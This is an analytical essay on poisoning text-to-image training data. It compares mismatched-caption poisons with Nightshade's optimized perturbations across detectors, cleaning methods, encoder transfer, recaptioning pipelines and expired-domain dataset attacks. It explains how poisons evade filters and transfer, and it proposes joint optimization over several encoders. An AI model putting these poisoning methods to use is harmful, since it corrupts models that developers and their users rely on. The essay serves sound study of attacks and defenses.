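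There is one outside test, in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, from the University of California, Davis. It used the trained detector as it was and gives these detection rates:

| Type of noise | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Nightshade | 93.8% |
| Glaze | 50.0% |
| Nightshade followed by Glaze | 100% |
| Random noise | 77.1% |
| Random noise, enlarged 2 times | 41.7% |
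| Random noise, enlarged 4 times | 0% |

The 93.8% and 99.98% results come from different tests, so the lower figure does not necessarily mean weaker detection. The Davis study describes the first three rows as results for images protected with the tools, but they appear among the results for 288 artificial images, which combine six types of noise with six masks at eight strengths. That gives 48 images per type, and 93.8% is 45 of 48. The researchers made these images by laying noise over a single clean picture, sometimes very faintly, so the three misses may be images where little of the noise was left.

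In the rest of the table, the detector never flagged the coarsest random noise, which was unlike anything in its training. It did flag most pictures with ordinary random noise, which is not a poison. Grainy photos taken in poor light contain similar noise, so the detector might make more mistakes on real web images than its perfect score suggests.

The Davis study also suggests why such perturbations are easy to learn. Both tools make changes that follow the picture's edges and shading rather than adding random specks, and these changes share a regular structure that an autoencoder can learn from examples.

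### Is a known perturbation easier to spot than a wrong caption?

Nightshade's optimized poison, as released, seems to be easier to detect than mismatched captions. LightShed caught 99.98% of Nightshade's images while discarding almost no clean data, whereas the alignment filter missed 11% of mismatched pairs and discarded a tenth of the clean ones. The optimized poison is therefore harder to find only when a developer checks just whether captions fit their images, and it loses that advantage once the developer has trained a detector on the same tool.

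But the detector has to be trained on examples of the poisoning method. An attacker who writes a new optimizer, or changes Nightshade's objective enough to give the perturbation a different structure, might get past it until someone collects new examples and retrains it. An alignment filter doesn't need examples, because a caption about a dog on a photo of a cat is wrong however the attacker produced it. The filter is also much easier to get, since open CLIP models are free to download, while Foerster and colleagues share their code only on request and for research, according to the LightShed project page.

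Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, point out that people who protect their images get only one chance. Once someone has copied a picture from the web, the artist can't update the perturbation in that copy, but a developer can check it years later with a better detector.

Neither check replaces the other. An unaltered cat photo contains no perturbation for LightShed to find. If the attacker perturbs the photo to get it past the alignment filter, as Wu and colleagues did, it is unclear whether LightShed would recognize the perturbation, since its training covered tools for protecting artwork.

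### Cleaning images instead of sorting them

A developer can also clean every image without first deciding which ones are poisoned, but this works only against optimized poisons. Removing the perturbation from an optimized poison leaves an ordinary dog photo with an accurate caption, which is useful training data. Cleaning a mismatched pair, such as a cat photo captioned "dog", leaves it just as harmful because the caption is still wrong.

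JPEG compression is the cheapest method, since it discards fine detail that people barely notice. Wu and colleagues tested it and two other simple methods on their perturbed pictures:

| Method | Wrong captions | Wrong captions, adapted attack | Attack success | Attack success, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0% | 89% | 4% | 94% |
| Blur | 11% | 42% | 9% | 76% |
| Added noise | 26% | 63% | 58% | 86% |

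Compression completely stopped the basic attack, but it failed as a defense once the attackers simulated compression while computing the perturbation. The simulation also made the pictures more resistant to blur and noise.

These results don't carry over directly to Nightshade. Wu and colleagues cleaned only the copies they sent to the captioning model, and trained the generator on the originals. This would leave a Nightshade poison intact, because its caption is already accurate and the perturbation is in the picture. The developer would have to train on the compressed pictures and accept some loss of quality. Compression might also remove only part of the perturbation. The Davis study found that Nightshade adds energy both at the finest scales, which compression tends to discard, and in broad, smooth variations, which it mostly keeps.

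Stronger methods use generative models. DiffPure adds noise to a picture and has a diffusion model remove it, in the hope that the perturbation disappears along with the noise. It cut the rate of wrong captions from Wu and colleagues' adapted attack to 1.7%, but it also damaged the clean pictures. Captions based on the cleaned pictures fit the originals less well, with average CLIP similarity falling from 0.31 to 0.24. A developer who discarded pairs below the usual cutoff of 0.2 would lose more than a quarter of the data. A model trained with these captions drew visibly worse pictures, and left out the birds when asked for two small birds on rocks by the sea.

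DiffPure is also slow, taking over 26 days to clean 50,000 images on a Titan RTX, or about 45 seconds per image. Making a Nightshade poison takes 94 seconds on the same kind of card, but the attacker processes only the poisons, while the developer has to clean every image. With 300 poisons among 100,000 pairs, the attacker needs about 8 hours of GPU time and the developer needs about 52 days.

Newer models make it easier to clean protected images. Pleimling and colleagues gave such images to ordinary image-editing models, including FLUX, Stable Diffusion 3 and GPT-4o, with simple instructions such as "Denoise the image". The open models compress the picture into features, add some noise and generate a clean version. A strength setting controls how far the result may depart from the original. The image-editing models removed the protection in eight case studies covering six protection schemes,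 and larger, more advanced models did it better. In a study with human participants, the cleaned images also did better than LightShed's on artwork protected with Mist, a tool similar in purpose to Glaze. The researchers then tried to make perturbations that would survive cleaning by including the cleaning model in the optimization, but they failed.

The case studies covered face manipulation, watermarks, tracing and style imitation, so they don't show directly that the method works on Nightshade. Nightshade is unlikely to resist it much better, since its perturbation also has to stay small. But an editing model may also change other details, which matters more for someone training a general model than for someone copying a style.

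An older method called IMPRESS suggests another way to find optimized poisons. According to the Davis study, IMPRESS looks for a picture that is close to the protected one and stays nearly unchanged when the generator's autoencoder compresses and rebuilds it. It partly removed perturbations like Glaze's, though later work disputes how well it works in practice.

The same principle could reveal a Nightshade poison. If an altered dog photo has almost the same features as a cat picture, the decoder should turn those features into something like the cat. A developer could rebuild each training picture with the encoder and decoder, then run the alignment filter on the result. A clean dog photo would still look like a dog, but a successful poison would look like a cat with a caption about a dog, a mismatch the filter is good at catching. A poison whose features only get partway to the cat's might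 pass, but it would also be weaker. The developer needs the encoder that the poisoner optimized against, and normally has it if the poison works. Testing this idea would take little compute because it requires no training.

### Can people see the poisons?

There is little direct evidence that people won't notice an optimized poison. The raters in the Nightshade study's main experiments judged generated pictures, not training pairs. Wu and colleagues didn't test their poisons on people either. They relied on limiting the change to each pixel value to 16/255, and showed examples. The closest evidence is the Glaze survey, in which most artists accepted the visible changes to their work. But those artists knew about the changes and were deciding whether to accept them, while an inspector has to decide whether an image has been changed at all.

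*Silent Branding Attack* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) shows how such a test could work, though for a different attack. The researchers hid company logos in training pictures and left the captions unchanged, so that a model trained on them would add the logo to pictures of many subjects. To poison a picture, they had an image model edit it in small steps until the logo appeared somewhere natural, such as on a backpack. Then they redrew only that area in the style of the picture. They had people accept or reject the resulting training images, and report that this evaluation supports their claim of stealth.

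The logo is plainly visible but goes unnoticed because it looks like part of the scene, whereas Nightshade's perturbation, which matches nothing in the scene, has to be faint to go unnoticed. The Silent Branding result is therefore little evidence of whether people would notice Nightshade's changes, but the same procedure would suit both poisons in this comparison. Inspectors would see a mixture of clean pairs, mismatched pairs and optimized poisons, and decide which ones to keep.

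The result would depend on whether the inspectors see the captions. If they do, they would reject nearly every mismatched pair, and the optimized poisons would probably escape detection much more often. If they see only the images, as when someone scrolls through a folder, the mismatched-caption poison would be harder to detect. A sharp photo of a cat gives no reason for suspicion, but an altered dog photo might have odd textures, especially in areas of flat color, where they are easier to see.

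People can realistically inspect only small datasets. At five seconds per pair, checking 100,000 pairs takes about 139 hours, which a few people could manage in a week or two, but checking two billion would take over 300 years. A few hundred poisons also do the most damage in small updates. A developer who checks these updates by hand could catch most mismatched pairs, but would still need a perturbation detector for the optimized poisons.

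## Transfer experiments: does the poison work on a model it was not made for

A poison that passes every filter still has to work on the model the developer is training. An optimized poison may be less effective if that model differs from the surrogate it was computed on. Mismatched pairs don't have this disadvantage, and two papers from the same laboratory give very different impressions of how large it is.

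### Mismatched pairs on different models

Wu and colleagues added 125 mismatched pairs per concept to updates of three public models:

| Model | Denoising network | Parameters | Passes over the training data | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | U-Net | 860 million | 102 | 85% |
| SDXL | U-Net | 2.6 billion | 51 | 93% |
| FLUX | Transformer | 12 billion | 26 | 100% |

FLUX has its own image encoder, and its denoising network is a transformer instead of the convolutional U-Net used in Stable Diffusion. The pairs worked best on FLUX, even though training went through them only a quarter as often as with Stable Diffusion 2.1. There is no sign that the pairs lost strength on the new architecture, but this doesn't prove that larger models are easier to poison, because the batch size changed along with the model.

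Mismatched pairs harm some models more than others. When Ding and colleagues used them to attack 100 words, 64% of Stable Diffusion 1.5's pictures for those words were accurate, compared with 90% for a clean model. The same attack left 56% accurate in SDXL instead of 88%, and 85% in Stable Diffusion 2.1 instead of 91%. Since models differ this much in how easily they learn a false association, a low success rate on another model doesn't necessarily mean that a poison failed to transfer. That rate is best compared with the success rate of a poison made for the same model.

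### Nightshade's transfer test

Shan and colleagues made Nightshade poisons with each of their four models and tried them on all four, using 200 poisons per concept. CLIP judged the results:

| Model used to make the poison | Trained from scratch | Stable Diffusion 2 | SDXL | DeepFloyd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 96% | 76% | 72% | 79% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 87% | 87% | 78% | 86% |
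| SDXL | 90% | 85% | 91% | 90% |
| DeepFloyd | 87% | 81% | 80% | 90% |

The columns are the models that received the poison. Success averages 91% when the receiving model is the one the poison was made for and 83% when it is a different one. Even the least successful combination spoiled 72% of the pictures.

The loss depends on the model under attack. It was largest on SDXL, where the figure fell from 91% with its own poisons to an average of 77% with poisons made for other models. On DeepFloyd, it fell only 5 points.

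SDXL was also the best surrogate for each of the other three models. Poisons made with SDXL did as well on DeepFloyd as those made with DeepFloyd itself, and on Stable Diffusion 2 they came within 2 points of that model's own. Shan and colleagues think this is because SDXL is a better model and extracts image features that generalize more widely.

The difference may also come from the anchor images and captions, because the surrogate generates the anchors and ranks the captions. The model trained from scratch learned from only a million pairs, so it presumably generates worse images of cats than SDXL does, and worse anchors would weaken its poisons on every model. Its poisons did reach 96% on the model itself, but that model was easy to poison with samples from any surrogate. Giving all four encoders the same anchors and captions would show how much of the difference comes from the encoders.

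### What the loss means in samples

A loss of eight points can mean that the attacker needs many more samples. When the surrogate and the victim were the same model, Nightshade reached 70–80% with 50 poisons. Five of the twelve cross-model combinations did no better than that with 200, so in those cases the attacker needs roughly four times as many.

The advantage of making poisons with the target model is clearest for SDXL. A hundred poisons made with SDXL spoiled 85% of its pictures, while 200 poisons made with any other model spoiled fewer. But poisons made with SDXL work as well, or nearly as well, on Stable Diffusion 2 and DeepFloyd as poisons made with those models.

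Shan and colleagues report cross-model results only for this dose. The gap might well be wider at 50 or 100 poisons, where each extra sample matters more. It might also persist at 1,000, since extra poisons can't fully make up for a poor match in the victim's encoder. Results at a second dose would help show whether a transferred poison is merely weaker or no longer improves with more samples.

Transferred poisons still seem to need fewer samples than ordinary mismatched pairs. It took 750 mismatched pairs to reach about 85% on the public models, while 200 transferred poisons, just over a quarter as many, reached 83%. As before, the comparison is uneven because only the transferred poisons use Nightshade's captions and anchors. Pairing the anchors directly with the captions would avoid the loss from changing encoders.

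### The same laboratory's later view

Wu and colleagues, four of whom also worked on Nightshade, wrote in 2025 that clean-label poisons made for one model probably have "low impact" on others. They treat the need to know the victim's feature space as a basic limitation of such poisons. This view is hard to reconcile with the 72–90% reported in the Nightshade study, and they offer no experiment to support it.

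Their experience with captioning models may explain the pessimism. Pictures they perturbed to mislead one captioning model misled other captioning models less than 1% of the time. Each of these models has its own image encoder, so the attack did fail to transfer between encoders. But these encoders are of a different kind from those in image generators, and the attack counts as a success only if the captioning model produces a specific wrong caption.

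### How closely related the encoders were

Both claims could be true if transfer depends on how similar the encoders are. SDXL's encoder is a retrained version of the one in Stable Diffusion 1 and 2. The model that Shan and colleagues trained from scratch followed the original latent diffusion recipe, so its encoder is probably related too. Excluding DeepFloyd, cross-model success averages 81%, but all of these transfers may be between models with related encoders, so the test provides very little evidence about transfer to a latent model with an unrelated encoder.

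Xue and Chen (2024) also found that perturbations carry over between latent diffusion models. In *Pixel is a Barrier*, they tried to clean protected pictures by adding noise and letting a latent model remove it. They measured the damage to edited versions of the pictures with FID, which is lower when a set of images is more like a reference set. One protection method had raised the FID from 166 to 297, and after cleaning it was 300. They attribute this to the perturbation disrupting the cleaning model as well.

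*On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models* (2023), however, found that adversarial images made with Stable Diffusion 1 worked well on Stable Diffusion 2, but not the other way round. The two models share an encoder, so the direction should make no difference if only the encoder mattered. But the study also found that the most vulnerable part was the denoising network, which differs between the two. Nightshade uses only the encoder to compute its perturbation, so it may not show the same asymmetry.

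A poison doesn't always transfer between closely related models. Lee and colleagues tested Nightshade on a version of Stable Diffusion's encoder that they had hardened against perturbations. They fine-tuned a diffusion model on 10,000 images, once with the original encoder and once with the hardened one. With changes of up to 8/255 per color value, the attack succeeded easily on the original encoder, even when poisons made up a small share of the data, but mostly failed on the hardened one. It still mostly failed with 100 poisons and changes of up to 15/255, which are clearly visible. In one example, a model with the hardened encoder still drew a cake for "cake" after poisoning meant to make it draw a car.

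What this means for transfer depends on which encoder produced the poisons. If it was the original, the poisons failed to transfer between two encoders that give clean pictures nearly the same features. If it was the hardened one, the poisons failed even against the encoder they were made for, which is worse for the attacker. Their test with Glaze is easier to interpret. Glaze isn't open source, so they presumably altered the pictures with the finished program and didn't recompute anything for the new encoder. When they switched encoders, the FID between edits of the altered pictures and edits of the originals fell from 86 to 57, so the pictures lost some of their protection.

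However, this encoder was built to resist perturbations. SDXL's encoder was retrained in the ordinary way, and poisons made with Stable Diffusion 2 still succeeded on SDXL 78% of the time.

### DeepFloyd, a model without an image encoder

The DeepFloyd result is the strangest in the Nightshade table. As Xue and Chen describe it, the model works directly on pixels, with no encoder to compress the picture into features. Its first stage makes a 64 by 64 pixel picture, a second enlarges it to 256 by 256, and a third can enlarge it to 1,024 by 1,024.

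Under the equivalence argument, Nightshade should then barely work on DeepFloyd. Without an encoder, the training loss depends on the pixels themselves, and the pixels of an altered dog photo still show a dog. DeepFloyd should learn roughly the same thing from the altered photo as from the original.

Poisons made for the other three models succeeded on DeepFloyd 79%, 86% and 90% of the time, even though shrinking the picture ought to weaken the poison further. Nightshade alters images of 512 by 512 pixels, so each pixel at DeepFloyd's first stage would average a block of 64. This averaging would shrink independent random noise by a factor of eight. Nightshade's changes include broad, smooth variations that would survive better, but the small picture would still look like a dog.

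Attacks on DeepFloyd in other settings have gone badly. Xue and Chen computed perturbations against each model in turn, then had that model edit the altered pictures. With changes of up to 16/255, the FID of the edited pictures changed as follows:

| Model | Unaltered pictures | Altered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 45 | 226 |
| DeepFloyd, first stage | 186 | 188 |
| DeepFloyd, second stage | 85 | 86 |

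DeepFloyd was almost unaffected, even though these perturbations were made for it. It was also good at cleaning perturbed pictures. In the test where the latent model left the FID at 300, DeepFloyd's later stages lowered it to 161, slightly better than the score for the unprotected pictures.

These are editing tests, and a model that resists a perturbation while editing could still learn something wrong from it in training. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) comes closer to training with an experiment on DreamBooth, a method for teaching a model a particular subject from a handful of photos. The paper altered the features directly and fine-tuned on those, so the attack couldn't exploit the encoder and became much weaker. The attack was meant to disrupt fine-tuning rather than turn one concept into another,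 but the result fits the idea that small changes do most of their damage through the encoder.

DeepFloyd's performance as a surrogate is just as odd. Nightshade's objective needs an encoder F, and DeepFloyd lacks the usual kind. If F returned the pixels themselves, the optimization would shift the dog photo's colors toward those of the cat picture. There is no obvious reason why Stable Diffusion's encoder would then represent the photo as a cat, but poisons made with DeepFloyd succeeded 81% of the time on Stable Diffusion 2. Shan and colleagues describe DeepFloyd only as having a different architecture, and don't name the feature extractor they used for it. Borrowing an encoder from a latent model would explain why poisons made with DeepFloyd work on other models, but not why poisons work on DeepFloyd itself.

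The success rate would count damage to DeepFloyd's dogs even if the poisons didn't turn them into cats, but it could miss some damage. If the model learned to draw dogs with the odd textures of the altered photos, the attack would score as a failure, because CLIP generally still recognizes Nightshade's altered photos as dogs and should recognize the model's dogs too.

That leaves the result without a good explanation. Someone could check it by updating one copy of DeepFloyd on 200 altered dog photos and another on the unaltered versions, then seeing whether only the first draws cats. Until then, the DeepFloyd result is weak evidence that Nightshade transfers to very different architectures, which Shan and colleagues included DeepFloyd to test.

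### Newer encoders

Developers have since moved to other encoders. *Making Reconstruction FID Predictive of Diffusion Generation FID* (2026) lists the encoders of Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX and Qwen-Image as separate models. Each keeps 16 numbers (channels) per position, compared with 4 in earlier Stable Diffusion versions, so FLUX's encoder turns a 512 by 512 picture into 65,536 numbers. FIBO Edit, an image-editing model, uses a video encoder that keeps 48 numbers per position but has a quarter as many positions. *REED-VAE* (2025), a study of repeated image editing, cautions that 16-channel encoders may behave differently from Stable Diffusion 2's.

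A limited search found no tests of Nightshade-type poisons on Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX, so the transfer claim is untested on these models. Their larger feature blocks might make even a direct attack harder, since the perturbation has more numbers to match within the same budget. The larger blocks also keep more of the original picture, and if an encoder kept everything, a small change could no longer make a dog look like a cat to the model. This is only a guess, because a larger encoder can also have more weaknesses to exploit.

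Attackers can at least run this kind of optimization on the new encoders. *Copying As Defense* (2026), a paper on protecting pictures from AI editing, includes an attack on the encoders of FLUX.1 Kontext and FIBO Edit. The attack pushes a picture's features toward those of a plain gray image. The researchers computed it separately for each encoder, so their results don't show whether a perturbation made for one would work on the other. Matching a gray image may also be easier than matching a particular cat.

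Transfer matters most for pictures that artists altered and posted before these encoders existed. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX came out in June and August 2024, after the Nightshade study. As a first test, which needs no training, a researcher could run a few hundred altered dog photos through FLUX's encoder and check whether their features lie closer to those of the original photos or those of the anchor images. If the features have hardly moved from the originals', there is little reason to expect the poison to work.

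### Optimizing against several encoders at once

A poisoner who doesn't know which encoder the developer will use could optimize against several. This had already improved transfer in poisoning attacks on image classifiers when Wu and colleagues tried it on captioning models. They minimized the average feature distance over eight open image encoders, using an optimization method designed to avoid solutions that work on only a few of them.

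Jointly optimizing the pictures against eight encoders raised the share that misled a captioning model outside that set from under 1% to 73% for LLaVA and 81% for BLIP-3, but only to 19% for CogVLM. The researchers suspect that CogVLM's encoder, which is newer and trained differently, has less in common with those eight. Joint optimization apparently helps most when the unknown encoder resembles one the attacker already has.

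Neither Shan and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues tried this with the encoders of image generators. A poisoner could average Nightshade's first term over the encoders of Stable Diffusion, SDXL and FLUX, with a separate set of anchor features for each. The three encoders would share one perturbation budget, so the poison would probably match each encoder's anchor features less closely than a poison made for that encoder alone.

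## What real training pipelines do to each poison

Before a model trains on a picture posted on the web, a crawler copies it, filters check it, and a program crops and resizes it. In most recent pipelines, another model also writes a new caption. This recaptioning corrects most mismatched pairs but seems to leave optimized poisons largely intact.

### Who writes the captions

Wu and colleagues went through the public documentation of 13 text-to-image models released between 2022 and 2024 to find out where their captions came from:

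| Models | Source of the captions |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 | Text from web pages |
| DALL-E 3, Imagen 3 | The company's own vision-language model |
| PixArt-α, PixArt-Σ, Kolors, Hunyuan-DiT, Stable Diffusion 3, SANA | A public vision-language model |
| SDXL, Lumina-T2X, FLUX | Not disclosed |

Nine of the ten documented models used at least some images from the internet. In 2023, OpenAI's DALL-E 3 report was the first to state that training on captions from a vision-language model made the generator much better. Every documented model since then has used such captions. The paper is inconsistent about FLUX, which it elsewhere mentions as a model with generated captions.

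Newer reports show the same practice at a larger scale. *MANZANO* (2025) used a billion image-text pairs with captions from several captioning models. *Lens* (2026) generated a caption for every image in its pre-training set and gives the prompt it used, which calls for enough detail to reconstruct the picture. *i1* (2026), an open recipe for training image generators, got better results with several generated captions per image than with one. The survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) concludes that the industry has standardized on captions from vision-language models.

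Public image collections are also moving toward generated captions. *GPIC* (2026) presents 100 million images with generated captions, because alt text is often missing or fits the picture badly. *MONET* (2026) offers captions from four models. *Steering Visual Generation in Unified Multimodal Models with Understanding Supervision* (2026) uses a vision-language model to recaption images from LAION, an older collection whose web captions Stable Diffusion had learned from.

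### A false caption rarely survives

Suppose an attacker posts a cat photo with the alt text "a photo of a dog". The developer's captioning model doesn't use the alt text and writes something like "a gray cat asleep on a windowsill". The pair is now ordinary training data about cats, and a thousand more like it would not change what the text-to-image model generates for "dog".

An attacker could compensate for the alignment filter's removals by posting about nine times as many mismatched pairs. If the developer recaptions everything and the captioning model makes no mistakes, the attack fails no matter how many mismatched pairs the attacker posts.

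Some developers still use the web text. *Nucleus-Image* (2026) uses a CLIP-based method to score how well each web caption fits its picture. The pipeline keeps captions that score above 0.65, and for those between 0.30 and 0.65, a model writes an improved caption from both the picture and the old text. A cat photo captioned "dog" should score below 0.65, but if it scores above 0.30, the captioning model receives the word "dog" with the picture and might include it in the new caption. The thresholds are hard to interpret. If the scores are plain CLIP similarities, hardly any web caption would reach 0.65, since even the generated captions in Wu and colleagues' clean data averaged only 0.31.

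Some pipelines also put information in the caption that the picture doesn't show. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes "knowledge captions" that include background information associated with an image. If a developer took this information from the page where the picture appeared, the page's author would again have some control over the caption.

Captioning models also make mistakes. Ananth, Liu and Cai (2026) point out in *VIVECaption* that these models sometimes describe things that aren't in the picture, and that the resulting mismatched pairs make generators worse. Scattered mistakes probably do little harm to any one word, because they link it to many different wrong images. A captioning model that regularly mistook one breed of dog for another would do more harm, because its mistakes would all teach the generator the same false association.

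### The altered photo keeps a true caption

A captioning model will still describe a dog photo altered with Nightshade as a dog, because the perturbation targets a different encoder. The new caption is about a dog but the image's features remain close to a cat's, so the poison keeps working. When Shan and colleagues replaced their poisons' captions with ones written by BLIP, an early captioning model, the attack success rate fell by less than 6 percentage points.

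Surviving recaptioning is probably the largest practical advantage of optimization, because it depends on the perturbation itself. Nightshade also needs fewer samples, but most of that reduction seems to come from captions and anchor images that anyone could copy.

But BLIP dates from 2022 and writes short captions. *Lens* allows up to 500 words per caption, and the captions in *Steering Visual Generation in Unified Multimodal Models with Understanding Supervision* average about 200 tokens (words or pieces of words). A caption that long might describe the sand, the waves, the red collar and the evening light as well as the dog. Shan and colleagues preferred focused captions for this reason, so long captions may well weaken the poison. They would also weaken what the model learns about "dog" from each clean dog photo, and it isn't obvious which effect is larger. One test would be to recaption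 the same 200 poisons with BLIP and with a current model, and train once on each version.

Cropping and resizing could also matter. *i1* crops each picture to a central square and resizes it before captioning, so that the caption doesn't mention anything that was cropped out. Nightshade matches the anchor's features position by position. A crop removes part of that match, and shrinking the picture smooths the perturbation. An unaltered cat photo with a mismatched caption has no perturbation, so these steps don't weaken it in the same way.

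Unified models, which can both describe pictures and draw them, might weaken the optimized poison more. *MANZANO* describes one such model. If a captioning model used the same image encoder as the generator, it might describe the altered dog photo as a cat. The caption would then match the features, and the generator would learn nothing false from the poison. This is speculation so far, because the published tests used captioning models with separate encoders.

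### Making the captioning model write the false caption

Wu and colleagues designed their perturbed pictures, which mislead a captioning model, for pipelines that recaption. The attack is a hybrid of the two poisons, in which the developer's own software writes the false caption. This is how the three poisons fare when the developer recaptions everything:

| Poison for "dog" | Picture posted online | New caption | What the generator learns to draw for "dog" |
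|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatched caption | A cat | About a cat | Nothing new |
| Optimized | A dog with a cat's features | About a dog | A cat |
| Captioner attack | A cat, altered to mislead the captioning model | About a dog | A cat |

The attacker can even give the altered cat photo accurate alt text, since the developer will replace that text. Anyone who finds the picture online sees a cat with a description of a cat.

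Wu and colleagues counted a picture as miscaptioned only if the new caption named the attacked concept, left out what the picture really showed, and matched a real picture of the attacked concept better than the picture it was written for. By this standard, the attack succeeded for 71% to 73% of pictures from LAION-Aesthetics and 89% to 93% from Photo-Concept-Bucket, across the open models LLaVA, BLIP-3 and CogVLM. The researchers think the rates differ because Photo-Concept-Bucket has more detailed photographs, where a perturbation is easier to hide than in a picture of an object on a plain white background.

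Changing the captioning prompt made almost no difference. The false captions matched the imitated picture nearly as well as its real captions did, whether the prompt asked for twenty words or as much detail as possible. Several captions from one model, as in *i1*, would therefore probably all be wrong in the same way.

The attack also worked on commercial services whose models the researchers couldn't inspect, though less often. Google's service miscaptioned 45% of the pictures and Microsoft's 42%. The success rate of over 73% that the paper's abstract gives for these services measures a later stage. The researchers trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 only on pictures that had already misled a service, and it failed to draw the attacked concept 73% of the time with Google's captions and 82% with Microsoft's. They reported the problem to both companies, and Microsoft replied that the work had no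 security impact.

Besides the filters and cleaning methods described earlier, Wu and colleagues tried a defense copied from Nvidia's SANA. Several captioning models describe each picture, and the pipeline picks one description at random, favoring those with higher CLIP scores. With three captioning models and the most random setting, 38% of the altered pictures got false captions, about what one would expect if the perturbation misled only one of the three models. The poison's success rate fell to 60%. Adapted versions of the attack weakened some of the defenses, including a setting that always kept the description with the highest CLIP score.

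Using several unrelated captioning models therefore seems a sensible precaution, and a developer who trains on *MONET* could do it at no extra cost. Many projects instead rely on a single family of models. *i1*, *GPIC* and *Steering Visual Generation in Unified Multimodal Models with Understanding Supervision* all use versions of Alibaba's Qwen-VL, so a perturbation that misled those models could affect several generators at once. Wu and colleagues didn't test Qwen-VL, and their success rates may not apply to it, since CogVLM proved much harder to mislead than the other two models when the attackers had no access to it.

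### Replacing the picture behind an existing caption

People who post pictures on their own websites control both the picture and the alt text. But false alt text is a drawback for an honest artist, because search engines and blind visitors rely on it. Nightshade suits such an artist better because the alt text can describe the picture truthfully.

An attacker usually can't change the captions in an existing dataset but may be able to change the images. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues estimated that $60 a year would buy enough expired domains to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. That is far more than the few hundred poisons in most experiments, but the captions describe whatever the old websites showed. If 0.1% of them were about dogs, the attacker would get about 40 dog captions. They could get more by choosing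 domains that had hosted many dog photos.

The attack also depends on people downloading the pictures from their original addresses, which they still do. Carlini and colleagues bought a few expired domains for each collection they studied and logged the requests. They recorded over 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

Their training test used 1,000 replaced pictures. Besides the misclassification described earlier, they tried to make Stable Diffusion's safety filter flag a harmless picture as unsafe, which worked more than 90% of the time. In both cases, though, they trained a CLIP model, not an image generator.

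An attacker could use the same route for either poison, pairing an old dog caption with a plain cat photo or an altered dog photo. Recaptioning would repair only the pair with the plain cat photo. A cryptographic hash, a short code that changes whenever the file does, would reveal either swap if the collection's maintainers recorded it when they first collected the picture and the person downloading the picture checks it. Six of the ten collections in the study adopted such checks after Carlini and colleagues contacted their maintainers. But three large collections released in 2023 came without hashes, even though the attack was already public.

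To look for signs that anyone had already used the attack, Carlini and colleagues also searched for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. Among the domains with more than ten images in Conceptual Captions, only one clearly fitted this pattern, and its new owner was showing an advertisement in place of every picture. They found no malicious case in LAION-400M either, although they checked only a few thousand of the 4.2 million domains with changed pictures. The searches covered data up to August 2022, so they can't rule out later attacks.

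### What has happened outside the laboratory

People downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in the five days after its release in early 2024. By March 2025, downloads had passed 2 million, according to Chicago magazine's *The Great AI Art Heist* (2025). These figures show that artists want such a tool, but they don't measure how many altered pictures artists posted or how many of those ended up in training data.

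Spoiling "dragon" in a model trained from scratch on LAION-Aesthetic would take about 12,500 poisons, according to the 2% rule from the Nightshade experiments. One altered dragon picture in the collection for every 160 Nightshade downloads would be enough in theory, but the pictures would also have to get past any perturbation detector, survive cropping and compression, and work on the developer's encoder.

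No documented case of either poison harming a deployed image generator had come to light by December 2026. Several publications suggest otherwise or are easy to misread:

- The OECD's *Artists Use Data Poisoning to Sabotage AI Image Generators* (2023), an entry in the organization's monitor of AI incidents, classifies the practice as a hazard instead of an incident because the underlying article reported no actual harm. The entry predates Nightshade's public release, so it says nothing about what happened afterward.
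- 80 Level's *OpenAI Describes Artists' Use of Glaze & Nightshade as "Abuse"* covers a statement in which OpenAI said it was making its systems more robust against "this type of abuse". The article takes this as a sign that the tools work. But a company could say the same about an attack that had never affected it.
- University of Chicago Magazine's *Poisoning the machine* reports on a talk by Ben Zhao, who co-leads the laboratory behind Nightshade. According to the article, a model with 500 poisoned prompts can generate only random pixels. Ding and colleagues' experiments, from the same laboratory, don't support anything so drastic, since 47% of their model's pictures were still usable after an attack on 500 words with optimized poisons.
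- TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, from August 2026, describes a growing online campaign to feed bad data to AI systems. It discusses the damage this might do to future models and doesn't identify a model that the campaign has damaged.

The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that the poisons fail. In 2023, Shan told Keegan that it was unclear what companies were doing about such attacks because they say so little. A developer who found that a new model drew cats for "dog" could return to an earlier version, remove the suspicious data and never mention it. If a released model drew the wrong thing for a common word, users would notice within hours, but it could draw an obscure art style badly for months without anyone suspecting poison.

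A poison might also have had no effect for ordinary reasons. There may have been too few altered pictures for any one word, or the developer may have removed them, used a newer encoder or avoided scraped images. Recaptioning alone could explain why mismatched captions had no effect. The public evidence doesn't show which explanation is right.

Shan told Keegan that artists also win if a company filters out their altered pictures, because the company then doesn't train on their work. By that standard, Nightshade could succeed without harming a model, but not if the developer removes the perturbation and trains on the cleaned pictures.

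Researchers could learn more without the companies' help by running a perturbation detector such as LightShed on a sample of recently scraped pictures and counting how many carry Nightshade's perturbation, broken down by subject. If they found only a handful of altered pictures among a million pictures of dragons, that would be enough to explain why "dragon" still works. If they found tens of thousands, its still working would be evidence that something in the pipeline is stopping the poison.
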